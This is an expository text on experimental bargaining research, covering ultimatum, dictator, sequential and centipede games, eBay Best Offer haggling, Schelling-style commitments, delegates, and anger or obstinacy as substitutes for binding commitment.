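| Smallest share | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest share | 50% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Offers rejected | 0 of 19 | 1 of 20 | – | – |

In the dictator games, where recipients could not reject the offer, the average share was 12 percentage points lower for $10 and 16 points lower for $100. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain between a quarter and two fifths of what proposers offered in the ultimatum games, and generosity the rest. This split probably overstates generosity, because dictators may give money to look decent to the experimenter. Individual gifts also varied much more in the dictator games than in the ultimatum games, where nobody offered less than 10 percent. Apparently even proposers who would rather have given nothing realized they needed to offer something.

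### Very large sums

In that experiment, responders rejected only one of the 39 ultimatum offers, a $10 share of $100. Researchers who want to study rejection often have few cases to work with, because proposers who expect low offers to fail rarely make them.

The inequality aversion model implies that people still reject unfair offers when a lot of money is at stake, since the sum being divided, *S*, does not appear in the condition for accepting. Many people expect the opposite. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in Indonesia with sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were about as willing to reject a given percentage offer as they were at low stakes, and proposers became slightly less selfish.

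Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the experiment in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* in eight villages in the Indian state of Meghalaya. They used sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers. Polachek and colleagues put the range at roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. A responder who rejected an offer of a tenth of the sum therefore lost about ten minutes' pay at the lowest stakes and about 160 hours' pay at the highest.

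As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share but more money. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an online summary of the experiment, reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stake. At the second-highest stake, about a month's income, they still rejected more than a quarter. The researchers also found fewer rejections at high stakes among offers of the same percentage, so the change in offers does not fully explain the fall in rejections.

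These results don't necessarily contradict Cameron's, because her largest sum lies between the two highest stakes in India. Perhaps people keep punishing unfair offers until the sum exceeds a few months' income. But with only one rejection in 24 offers, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent. Polachek and colleagues cite a warning by Larney and colleagues (2019) that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern holds for people in general.

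If the pattern does hold, the simple inequality aversion model is wrong, or at least incomplete, because responders consider how much money they lose by rejecting an offer as well as how unfair it is. Responders accept more readily when the sum is large, which gives proposers a reason to offer a smaller share, but a proposer who stands to lose a year's income also has good reason to be careful. The proposers in India did lower the share they offered, so the first effect seems to have outweighed the second.

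### Offers made in turn

In the ultimatum game, a proposer has to look only one move ahead. To test longer chains of reasoning, economists let the responder make a counteroffer. In the three-round game that Johnson and colleagues used, the sum to be divided is $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. One player, Anna, makes the offers in rounds one and three, and the other, Ben, makes the offer in round two. If Ben rejects Anna's last offer, both get nothing.

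Backward induction starts with the third round, which is an ultimatum game over $1.25. If both players want only money, Anna can keep practically all of it. In the second round, Ben therefore has to offer her $1.25 of the $2.50, which leaves him $1.25. In the first round, Anna offers Ben the $1.25 he could get by waiting and keeps $3.75, and he accepts.

| Round | Sum | Who makes the offer | What the other player must get | What is left for the one who offers |
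|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 | Anna | almost $0 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $2.50 | Ben | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 1 | $5.00 | Anna | $1.25 | $3.75 |

If Anna looks only as far as round two, she sees that Ben will make the offer over $2.50 but overlooks that she could reject it and make a counteroffer. She concludes that he can keep the whole $2.50, so she offers him that much in round one, which is an even split. An even split in this game may therefore come from someone who wants to be fair or from someone selfish who doesn't look far enough ahead.

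Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that the subgame-perfect equilibrium for players who care only about money predicted little of what people did in sequential bargaining games. The player who made the first offer had an advantage whether or not the equilibrium predicted one.

Ochs and Roth's most striking finding was that some players rejected an offer and then proposed less for themselves than they had just turned down. Suppose Anna offers Ben $1.50 of the $5. Ben refuses, and in the next round he proposes to split the remaining $2.50 evenly. He now gets $1.25 at best, so refusing cost him at least 25 cents. Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers cared about more than money, and they found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from earlier experiments.

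Inequality aversion can explain Ben's behaviour. With $1.50 for him and $3.50 for Anna, he is $2 behind, so the offer is worth 1.50 − 2α to him. An even split of the smaller sum is worth $1.25. He prefers the even split if α is above 1/8, which is much lower than the α needed to reject a 20 percent offer in the ultimatum game. But Ben might also do the same thing out of carelessness. He may reject the offer hoping for more, without checking how much will be left, and then find that he can get more only by asking for an unreasonable share.

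### What the robots and the training showed

Johnson and colleagues helped to resolve this ambiguity by recording what people looked at. They hid the three sums behind on-screen boxes that subjects had to open with the cursor, and found that untrained subjects showed limited lookahead.

In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues described earlier, replacing human opponents with robots removed just under a third of the gap between people's offers and the equilibrium, and teaching people backward induction removed the rest. Failed backward induction therefore seems to account for roughly two thirds of the gap. The researchers likewise conclude that most of the gap came from limited computation and some from fairness.

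The division is only approximate. People may have been polite to robots out of habit, in which case instruction also removed some fairness. They may also have learned from the lesson what the experimenters regarded as a good answer, and so felt free to be greedy. But politeness doesn't explain why they looked ahead so little.

The same study also paired trained people with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium of $1.25 and the $2.11 that untrained people offered each other. Understanding the game therefore helped the trained players less than it would have if everybody had understood it. Somebody who doesn't see why $1.25 is the most they can hope for may well refuse it.

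Anna can calculate whether to try the equilibrium offer of $1.25 anyway. Suppose Ben always accepts $2.11, which leaves her $2.89. Suppose also that if he refuses $1.25, he offers her half of the remaining $2.50. If *p* is the probability that he accepts $1.25, the low offer earns her 3.75*p* + 1.25(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 2.89 only if *p* is above 66 percent. As in the ultimatum game, she needs to know how people respond to low offers, which she can't learn from the subgame-perfect solution.

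Limited lookahead also occurs when the stakes are large. Klein Teeselink and colleagues studied a game on *The Price Is Right* in which three contestants take turns spinning a wheel once or twice. The highest total wins, but anyone who goes over a dollar is out. The first contestant should consider both of the others before deciding whether to spin again, but many seem to have maximized only their chance of beating the next contestant. Fairness can't explain this, because the contestants were competing for a prize that only one could win. Contestants' choices improved over the decades, perhaps because later contestants had watched earlier ones.

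### Chess players and the centipede game

If failures of backward induction come from a lack of practice, chess players should do better than most people, since they often work out what will follow from a move. Two groups of economists tested chess players with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. A pot of money doubles with every pass. Whoever stops takes four fifths of it, and the other player gets the rest.

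The table shows the payoffs that Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, used with highly ranked chess players. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching exercise on their experiment, describes the same game.

| Move | Who decides | Anna gets if the game stops here | Ben gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $4 | $1 |
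| 2 | Ben | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Anna | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Ben | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | Anna | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Ben | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 |

Ben should stop at move 6, because he gets $128 instead of $64. Anna foresees this and should stop at move 5, where she gets $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Anna should stop on the first move and take $4, although both players would get far more if they kept passing.

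In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's centipede game experiment, published in 1992, only about 5 percent of subjects stopped at the first move. Among Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players, 69 percent did, as did every Grandmaster who moved first. This looks like strong evidence that expertise helps.

Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) then tried the centipede game on another set of strong chess players, and almost none of them stopped at the first move. The same players also played Race to 100, which has no money to share. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because whatever the other adds, she can then bring it to 100. By the same logic, she wants to reach 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Many of the chess players solved this game, but those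 who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

A selfish player who can do backward induction perfectly well may still pass, because she needs very little confidence in her opponent to do so. If Anna stops at move 1, she gets $4. If she passes and plans to stop at move 3, she gets $16 when Ben passes and $2 when he stops. When *q* is the probability that Ben passes, passing is better if

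16*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 4

which means that *q* must be above 1/7, or about 14 percent. The condition is the same at every later move except the last. In Goeree and Holt's two-move game, by contrast, Anna needed to be 86 percent sure of Ben before it made sense to pass.

The two groups of chess players may therefore have been equally good at backward induction but had different beliefs about one another. A player should stop if they expect the others to stop at once, and pass if they expect the others to pass. In support of this, a laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that results came closer to the subgame-perfect equilibrium when students played against chess players than they usually do when students play each other. The students had presumably not become better at backward induction, but they had reason to expect their opponents to play differently. It is still unclear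 what the first group of chess players had been told or had assumed about one another that made them so suspicious.

A machine that always stopped at the first move could not be exploited in this game, but it would earn very little against most people. If 95 percent of opponents pass at move 2, a machine in Anna's seat that waits until move 3 to stop earns $15.30 on average, instead of the $4 it would get by stopping at the first move.

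### Haggling on eBay

People haggling over real goods know less than players in a laboratory, because neither side knows the worst price the other would accept. The largest body of evidence on such bargaining comes from eBay, where sellers can let buyers make offers below the advertised price. Under this system, called Best Offer, NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* reports that the seller has 48 hours to accept, reject or counter an offer, the buyer then has 48 hours to do the same, and each side can make up to three offers.

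The rules resemble a well-known model in which two players make alternating offers for as long as they like. Suppose the sum they are dividing halves in value after every rejection. If *x* is the share that the player making an offer can keep, then the other player could reject the offer and keep a share *x* of the halved sum. She must therefore get *x*/2 now, so *x* = 1 − *x*/2, and the player making the offer keeps two thirds. As in the three-round game, rational players who know each other's payoffs agree immediately.

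Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied 88 million listings, of which more than 25 million led to bargaining. About one third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in delayed agreement or no agreement.

Bargaining on eBay can be slow or fail even when buyers and sellers reason well. If a seller can't tell a buyer who values an old camera at $100 from one who values it at $60, she may refuse $60 and wait to see whether the buyer offers more. The buyer may refuse a good price to suggest that he values the camera less than he does. As a result, some sales fail that would have benefited both sides. Researchers can't see what the camera is worth to either person, so they usually can't tell a sensible refusal from a mistake, though they could in the laboratory.

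Some of the failures are avoidable, however. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, add a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that messages reduced the rate of breakdown by 14 percent among the people who used them. People started writing messages at once, but the benefit took time to appear, and the texts were consistent with regular users learning what to write.

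Buyers and sellers who haggle on eBay also tend to split the difference. If the seller asks $100 and the buyer offers $60, a counteroffer of $80 is unusually common, and the other side often accepts such offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same pattern in seven settings, including used-car sales, insurance claims, auto-rickshaw fares and negotiations over trade tariffs.

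Splitting the difference is fair only if the two offers were reasonable, even though it sounds like a fairness norm. Keniston and colleagues show that fully strategic bargainers who are unsure of each other's valuations could also split the difference in equilibrium. If everyone expects the midpoint, asking for more may only signal that you are difficult to deal with. But such games usually have many equilibria, and strategic reasoning alone doesn't explain why people in such different trades settle on this one, though a shared idea of fairness might.

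A buyer can try to exploit a seller's habit of splitting the difference. If the asking price is $100 and the buyer opens at $40 instead of $60, the seller counters with $70 instead of $80, so every dollar off the opening offer lowers the counteroffer by 50 cents. If both sides keep splitting the difference, the opening offer matters even more, because the price approaches one third of the asking price plus two thirds of the first offer. That is about $73 after an opening offer of $60 and $60 after an opening offer of $40. But the seller may take $40 as an insult or a waste of time and not reply at all. Before opening low, the buyer would need to know how often that happens, just as a proposer in the ultimatum game needs to know the acceptance rates.

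## Binding commitments made before bargaining

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom of choice. A buyer who opens at $40 on eBay, for example, wants the seller to take the figure seriously, but the seller knows the buyer can offer more later. The buyer would be in a stronger position if he couldn't.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing that he won't pay more achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet. He is better off walking away at any price above $16,000, so the seller must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling to him.

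For this to work, the seller has to know about the bet and understand it, and the bet must be hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people. He also has to commit himself before the seller does. If she has already bound herself to take no less than $19,000, his bet only prevents a sale.

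To show the danger of both sides committing at once, Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and are bound by their offers as soon as they sign them. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they can be stuck with incompatible demands, and a sale that would have benefited both fails. Someone known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because the other person can't deter him with a letter and so has to avoid committing herself.

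To work, a commitment also has to threaten the other side with losing something. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) had pairs bargain over contributions to a project that benefited both players. One player proposed a payment between them, and if the other accepted it, both had to contribute. When the experimenters bound the first player to contribute whatever happened, the agreement rate fell from 72 to 36 percent. The first player could no longer charge for a contribution that the other would get anyway.

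Schelling mentions only in passing that his house buyer would fail if the seller got angry enough to refuse out of spite. Experiments suggest this exception matters a great deal.

### Dividing 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros in pairs. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds, met a new partner in every round, and played one of three versions:

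- In the ultimatum version, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer could not see when he made his offer.
- In the responder-only version, the proposer saw her minimum first. She could raise it afterwards but not lower it, so it committed her.
- In the simultaneous version, both players committed at the same time to a minimum for themselves, saw each other's commitments, and then played the ultimatum game within those limits.

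Backward induction shows what a responder who alone can commit should demand. If she commits to *c* euros, the proposer can offer her *c* and keep 12 − *c*, or he can offer less and end up with 2. If he wants only money, he gives in as long as

12 − *c* ≥ 2

which means that *c* can be as high as 10. Her earnings rise by a euro with every euro she demands up to 10, and above 10 they drop to nothing. She should therefore demand 10, or perhaps 9 to give the proposer a definite reason to agree.

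Nobody demanded 10, and most responders asked for about 6, an even split. In the later rounds of the responder-only version, about 80 percent demanded 5 or 6. In the ultimatum version, about 80 percent of experienced proposers claimed more than 6 for themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their power less aggressively than proposers did.

That comparison probably overstates the responders' restraint. Because the proposer gets 2 euros even without a deal, entirely selfish people would also claim less as committed responders (10 euros) than as ultimatum proposers (12 euros). The proposers in the experiment offered about 40 percent on average and kept about 7.20 euros, 5.20 more than they would have had without a deal. A responder who got 6 euros gained the full 6. Measured by the gain over having no deal, responders asked for slightly more than proposers did. People in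 both roles stayed much closer to an even split than to the equilibrium.

Responders still benefited from committing, earning about 5.90 euros on average by the last round of the responder-only version, compared with about 3.60 in the ultimatum version. The paper concludes that they earned more than proposers, but its own test found no difference between the two. Proposers earned about the same in both versions, so the responders' gain came almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed.

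When only responders could commit, agreement rates in the last rounds were 21 percentage points higher than in the ultimatum version, and when both sides could, they were 26 points higher. Almost every pair then agreed. Part of the increase may be because proposers could see the responder's commitment, whereas in the ultimatum version they had to guess the responder's minimum. Agreement in the ultimatum version did not become more common with practice.

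### Why proposers committed too

In the simultaneous version, proposers had nothing to gain by committing. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, prove that if both sides can commit at a small cost before a single round of bargaining, the proposer should not commit, and the responder gets the entire gain from agreement. The proposer sees the responder's demand before making his offer, so he can always match it and keep the rest.

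Suppose a proposer in the 12-euro game commits to 6. If the responder has committed to 5, he offers her 5 and keeps 7, as he would have without committing. If she has committed to 7, the two demands add up to 13 and he gets 2 euros. Without his commitment, he could have offered her 7 and kept 5.

Proposers committed anyway, mostly to 5 or 6, and by the last round their commitments were indistinguishable from the responders'. By then committing cost them almost nothing, because nearly all responders also demanded 5 or 6. Two commitments to 6 also form a Nash equilibrium, and committing is a mistake only if the responder might ask for more.

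Proposers as a group may even have benefited from being able to commit. Responders demanded slightly less in the simultaneous version than in the responder-only version, and proposers earned about 0.38 euros more by the last round. A proposer's commitment couldn't affect his current partner's demand, because she chose it before she saw his. But a responder who had met several proposers committed to 6 had learned that asking for 7 got her nothing.

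### Four explanations for modest demands

One of the four explanations Chlaß and Miettinen consider is inequality aversion, which pulls demands towards an even split. They argue that it cannot on its own explain why committed responders stayed so much closer to that split than ultimatum proposers did.

Another explanation is quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often the more they lose by them. A proposer who would keep only 3 euros loses just 1 euro by refusing, so he will often refuse, and a responder does better by asking for less than 10. This fits the responder-only version. But the model also implies that proposers in the simultaneous version commit to less than responders do, because committing can only hurt them, and the students' choices contradict this.

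The third explanation is reciprocity. In the model that Chlaß and Miettinen use, a player becomes spiteful when the other player's earlier move has put an equal payoff out of her reach. A spiteful player subtracts θ euros for every euro the other gets. If a responder demands *c*, and *c* is more than 6, giving in is worth 12 − *c* − θ*c* to the proposer, while refusing is worth 2. He refuses if

*c* > 10 / (1 + θ)

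With a spite level θ of two thirds, the proposer refuses every demand above 6. In the ultimatum version, a responder with the same θ refuses offers below 4, so a selfish proposer claims 8. The same level of spite can therefore produce an even split in the first game and an uneven split in the ultimatum version. The splits differ because the proposer's 2 euros make refusing less costly for him.

The last explanation is that people care about equal opportunity, so they mind having fewer options than the other player as well as less money. An ultimatum proposer can choose among many divisions, while the responder can only accept or reject, so the responder may feel entitled to compensation. A commitment reduces the proposer's options, which makes the players' opportunities more equal.

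Chlaß and Miettinen tested this idea with a questionnaire on moral reasoning. Responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights set higher minimums in the ultimatum version, as the theory implies. But proposers who reasoned this way claimed more for themselves at first, and this effect disappeared only by the last rounds.

They favour reciprocity and equal opportunity over the other two. The data can barely distinguish between these two explanations, since both imply more equal and more frequent agreements when people can commit. The reciprocity model's close fit also depends partly on a value of θ that suits the results.

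### Commitments too weak to bind

No player in the 12-euro game could back out of a commitment. In an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders could choose how firmly to bind themselves. Each announced a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty she would pay for accepting less. The proposer saw both figures before making his offer.

Suppose a responder demands 7 euros out of 10 and commits to paying 3 if she accepts less. If the proposer offers 5, she can reject it and get nothing, or accept it, pay the 3, and keep 2. She will accept anything above 3, so a selfish proposer offers only slightly more than that. To make him offer 7, she has to set the penalty at 7 or more. The smaller penalty still raises his offer, because without it he could have offered her almost nothing.

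Proposers conceded more when responders' commitments were strong enough to bind, but many responders chose weaker ones. Some may have wanted insurance against a proposer who wouldn't give in, since a responder who can back down at low cost still gets something, whereas a fully committed one gets nothing. Others may not have realized that a low cost of backing down shows the proposer how little he needs to offer.

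Proposers could commit too, and Chen, Wang and Zong varied whether responders learned of this before choosing their own commitments. Responders did not react to this information, which is evidence that they were not insuring against a clash between two commitments. They may still have feared that a proposer who was free to give in would refuse out of anger.

### Bargaining through delegates

Schelling noted that a bargainer can also commit by sending an agent who has fixed instructions or his own reasons to hold out. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), summarized in Poulsen's *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (2007), tested this in the ultimatum game. In one version, the responder gave a delegate a pay scheme that the proposer could see, and the delegate earned nothing if there was no deal. A responder who wants only money should pay the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share.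 The delegate then has no reason to accept less, so the proposer has to offer that share to get a deal.

No responder wrote such a contract. Most paid the delegate more for a larger share, which gave him a reason to accept a middling one. Even so, responders' average share of the money rose from 39.2 to 48.8 percent and proposers' fell from 49.2 to 39.4 percent, so the two sides almost exactly swapped shares. As in the 12-euro game, people seem to have used the power to commit about as boldly as others use the power to propose. They played each game only once, so they might have become bolder with more practice.

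Proposers also gained from using delegates, which is surprising because a proposer who makes a final offer is already committed to it. Fershtman and Gneezy's explanation is that responders were less willing to reject a low offer when doing so also deprived the delegate of his pay. When delegates were optional, 75 percent of proposers hired one.

### Choosing not to know

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, studied a less obvious commitment, choosing not to see the other side's demand. It puts a bargainer in the same position as Schelling's bargainer who can't be reached by mail. In their game, Ben first chooses whether he will see Anna's demand, and Anna learns his choice. Anna then asks for some part of 100 points, and Ben asks for some part after her. If their demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. If Ben is selfish and sees Anna's demand, he takes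 whatever is left, so she can ask for 99. If he won't see it, she can't count on him to give way, and both have good reason to ask for 50.

Fewer than 40 percent of people in Ben's role chose not to look in the first round, but by the end of 15 rounds more than 85 percent chose not to. Those who did not look earned 46.3 points on average, and those who looked earned 31.2, because Annas asked for about 63 points when they knew Ben would see the demand and about 50 when they knew he would not. In a control condition, Anna did not find out whether Ben had chosen to look, so he could not influence her by staying ignorant. Only 18 percent of Bens chose not to look in that condition.

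Poulsen, who analyzed the same experiment, argues that fairness can't explain the slow start. Not looking leads to an even split, so a fair-minded Ben has even more reason to do it than a selfish one. Annas did not seem to resent it, since they asked for more than 50 in only 5 of the 382 cases when Ben chose not to look. Poulsen suggests that people start out in the habit of treating information as useful and need time to unlearn it. Poulsen and Roos also found that Bens were more likely to avoid looking if they had earned well by doing so before.

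Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010), in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, found a similar delay with open threats. In their experiment, 144 students in Granada played a game in which each of two players could be soft or hard. Two soft players got 5 euros each, and two hard players got 2 each. If only one was hard, that player got 8 and the other got 4. Normally the player who moves first should be hard, because the other then does better by being soft and getting 4 instead of 2.

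In one condition, the second mover could bind herself in advance to be hard whatever the first mover did, and show him that she had. His best response was then to be soft, which gave her 8 instead of 4. People did not recognize how powerful this threat was in the first round, but learned gradually over the next ten. Dislike of unequal outcomes does not obviously explain the delay, because the outcome without the threat is just as unequal in the other direction.

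### Telling the reasons apart

A bargainer who doesn't use a commitment may not have noticed that it would help, or she may have noticed but thought it unfair or expected the other side to refuse.

If people don't use the move at first because they fail to see it, they should start using it with practice, even though its fairness hasn't changed. The experiments in Copenhagen, by Poulsen and Roos, and in Granada fit this pattern. But they don't prove that people failed to see the move, because some players in Ben's role may have understood it from the start and doubted that Anna would. An experimenter could check this by paying these players to predict Anna's demand.

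The responders in the 12-euro game did not have this difficulty. From the first round, they committed to much more than responders in the ultimatum version were holding out for. This may be because insisting on a figure is a more familiar tactic than refusing to look at one. With practice, demands in the responder-only version rose by only about one cent per round.

It is harder to tell whether these responders thought a larger demand unfair or expected proposers to refuse it. If fairness alone held them back, they might have demanded about what people keep in dictator games, where nobody can refuse. In Carpenter et al.'s experiment, people kept 67 to 75 percent, equivalent to 8 or 9 of the 12 euros. Because demands of 6 were lower, many responders probably expected resistance too, although comparing different experiments is only a rough guide. Telling responders that they were facing a robot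 that agrees to anything above 2 euros would be a better test, because they would have no reason to fear refusal.

People have good reason to expect resistance. Poulsen also describes an experiment, run with Tan, in which proposers in an ultimatum game could look up the smallest offer the responder would accept. Many declined to look and offered half. Many of those who looked refused to offer most of the money even when they knew the responder would accept nothing less.

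However, the option to commit may help a bargainer even if she doesn't use it. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) had students take a quiz and then bargain over a salary budget for up to ten minutes. In one condition, the student with the higher score could make a final offer at any time, which she could not then withdraw. Only 3 of 29 did so, yet the higher scorers' average share in agreed deals was 60 percent, compared with 55 percent without the option.

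The higher scorers did not open with larger demands when they had the option to commit. Their opponents conceded more, with counteroffers that left the higher scorer 54 percent instead of 45. Fairness probably doesn't explain why so few people used the option, because 25 of the 29 who had it considered it perfectly fair and legitimate. They may not have needed it, since their opponents had already conceded.

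### What an opponent able to commit could gain

An opponent who can commit needs to know how often people refuse demands of different sizes. The table shows the figures for a responder in the 12-euro game, assuming that proposers always agree to 6.

| Responder demands | Proposer keeps | Proposer loses by refusing | Acceptance rate needed to beat a demand of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 86% |
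| 8 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 60% |

In the late rounds of the responder-only version, about a fifth of responders demanded more than 6 euros and almost every pair reached agreement, so most of these larger demands must have succeeded. A machine playing as responder could probably have got 7 euros regularly, and perhaps 8. If it had demanded the equilibrium amount of 10, it would have needed three in five proposers to accept a deal that gained them nothing just to match the students' earnings. Judging by how proposers reacted in Poulsen and Tan's experiment, it would probably have earned less than the students did.

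Profiting from people who fail to commit themselves would be harder for a machine. In Poulsen and Roos's game, Anna asked for about 13 points more on average when Ben had chosen to look at her demand. But Ben often responded to a large demand by asking for too much himself, which left both players with nothing. As a result, Anna earned 45.9 points on average when Ben looked and 46.1 when he did not, even though looking instead of committing lost Ben about 15 points.

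## Anger and stubbornness as substitutes for binding commitment

Most bargainers have no contract, delegate or enforceable bet to hold them to a threat. Without one, a threat is credible only if others think the bargainer would carry it out at a loss to herself. She may really be willing to do so, because she loses her temper or never gives way, or she may only have convinced others that she is.

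### A temper as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a known disposition to anger can work as a commitment. Suppose a landlord is thinking of keeping a tenant's $200 deposit for no good reason. If the tenant sued, he would have to return it and pay a fine, but she would lose $300 in wages. If he knows that she cares only about money, he will keep the deposit, because suing would leave her $100 worse off. But if he knows that anger would make her sue anyway, he will return it, and she will get her money back without losing any wages.

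Frank's argument is strongest when two people deal with each other only once but know each other's character. A calculating tenant can threaten to sue, but the landlord can tell by backward induction that she won't. Anger makes the threat credible because an angry tenant will want to sue when the time comes. She doesn't need to plan anything or understand why her temper helps her. This effect could also explain why evolution favoured an emotion that makes people act against their own interests.

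One objection is that people can fake anger. Suppose one tenant in ten is truly hot-tempered, and half of the calm ones can fake it convincingly. Out of 100 tenants, 55 then seem hot-tempered but only 10 would sue, so the landlord gains on average by keeping the deposit unless the fine is above $900. Frank answers that anger has outward signs, such as a flushed face, that are hard to produce at will. His argument therefore depends on how good people are at acting and at spotting an act.

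Anger can also leave a person worse off. A landlord who has never met the tenant doesn't know about her temper, so it doesn't deter him, and she sues and loses $100. If anger overrides calculation, we should sometimes see people pay to act on it even when this can't influence anybody.

### Refusing money when refusal cannot punish

Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, tested this with the impunity game, which is like the ultimatum game except that the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. If he takes 800 yen and offers her 200, she can only choose between 200 and nothing. In a private version, he never learns what she chose.

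In Yamagishi and colleagues' impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers, whether or not the proposer would find out, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. Inequality aversion can't explain these refusals, because they make the split more unequal. A wish to hurt the proposer's earnings can't explain them either, because refusing leaves those earnings unchanged. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger leads people to disregard immediate consequences, which over time earns them a reputation for reliably standing up to unfair treatment.

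However, the responders may have wanted to impress the experimenters, who could have found out what each of them chose. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, removed this possibility. Students in Hefei, China, took an envelope with their share of the money into a cubicle, where they either kept the money or left it in the envelope, and then dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. When the offer was 2 yuan out of 10 and nobody could find out what they did, 31 percent left the money, compared with 53 to 59 percent when an experimenter was watching, when the proposer would learn of the choice, or both. Many refusals therefore seem to depend on someone else knowing about them.

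The remaining 31 percent are weaker evidence for anger than they look. Two yuan was worth about 30 US cents, so students gave up little by refusing it. The proposers did not exist, and some students may have suspected this. Some people also apparently refuse money for reasons other than feeling cheated. On a questionnaire about other possible offers, 8 percent of the students in the private condition said they would refuse an even split, and 24 percent said they would refuse 8 yuan out of 10.

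*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) found far fewer refusals. Students in Utrecht played 48 games with changing partners, half of them ultimatum games and half private impunity games. The proposer chose between an even split and an 80:20 split without knowing which game it was, so responders had no reason to expect better offers in one than in the other. They rejected 33 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, although they reported being angrier in the impunity game. Electrodes on some responders' faces recorded how much they frowned, and frowning did not predict rejection. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers to retaliate against the proposer, and mostly accept them when they can't retaliate.

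The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Yamagishi and colleagues thought refusals were rare in an earlier impunity experiment because its instructions didn't use the words "accept" and "reject", but the Utrecht experiment used those words. Repetition may matter more. A student who switches between the two games has many chances to notice that refusing achieves nothing in one of them, whereas a student in Hefei made a single choice.

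A refusal that nobody learns of can't be a strategic move against the proposer. But Frank's argument needs only that proposers expect refusals and offer more because of them, as many seem to do in the ultimatum game, whether or not responders are strategic. A taste for revenge deters proposers just as well as blind anger does, if a refusal hurts them. The difference matters when a proposer can protect himself from the consequences of a refusal, because he then has little to fear from responders like those in Utrecht.

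A proposer may also be able to defuse the anger. In ultimatum games, Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that responders could be more willing to reject when they had less opportunity to express their emotions. Letting the other side complain may therefore cost less than making a better offer. Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers*, found that many people chose not to learn whether an offer was unfair when they had that option. Someone who saw her anger as a bargaining asset would have no reason to avoid information that could provoke it.

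### The value of seeming obstinate

A bargainer without a temper can still pretend to be unreasonable. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, give the standard example of US President Richard Nixon's "madman theory", which held that adversaries would back down if they believed he was irrational. The pretence can work only if some people really are unreasonable. Economists study a simple case called the obstinate type, a bargainer who makes one demand and never retreats from it, whatever the consequences.

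In 2000, the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published a model in which each bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate. Flexible bargainers then copy the obstinate ones. If Anna offers an even split, she reveals that she is flexible, and Ben, who for all she knows is obstinate, has no reason to give way. If she makes the demand an obstinate person would make, he can't tell whether she is flexible. Both therefore hold out, each hoping the other will concede first.

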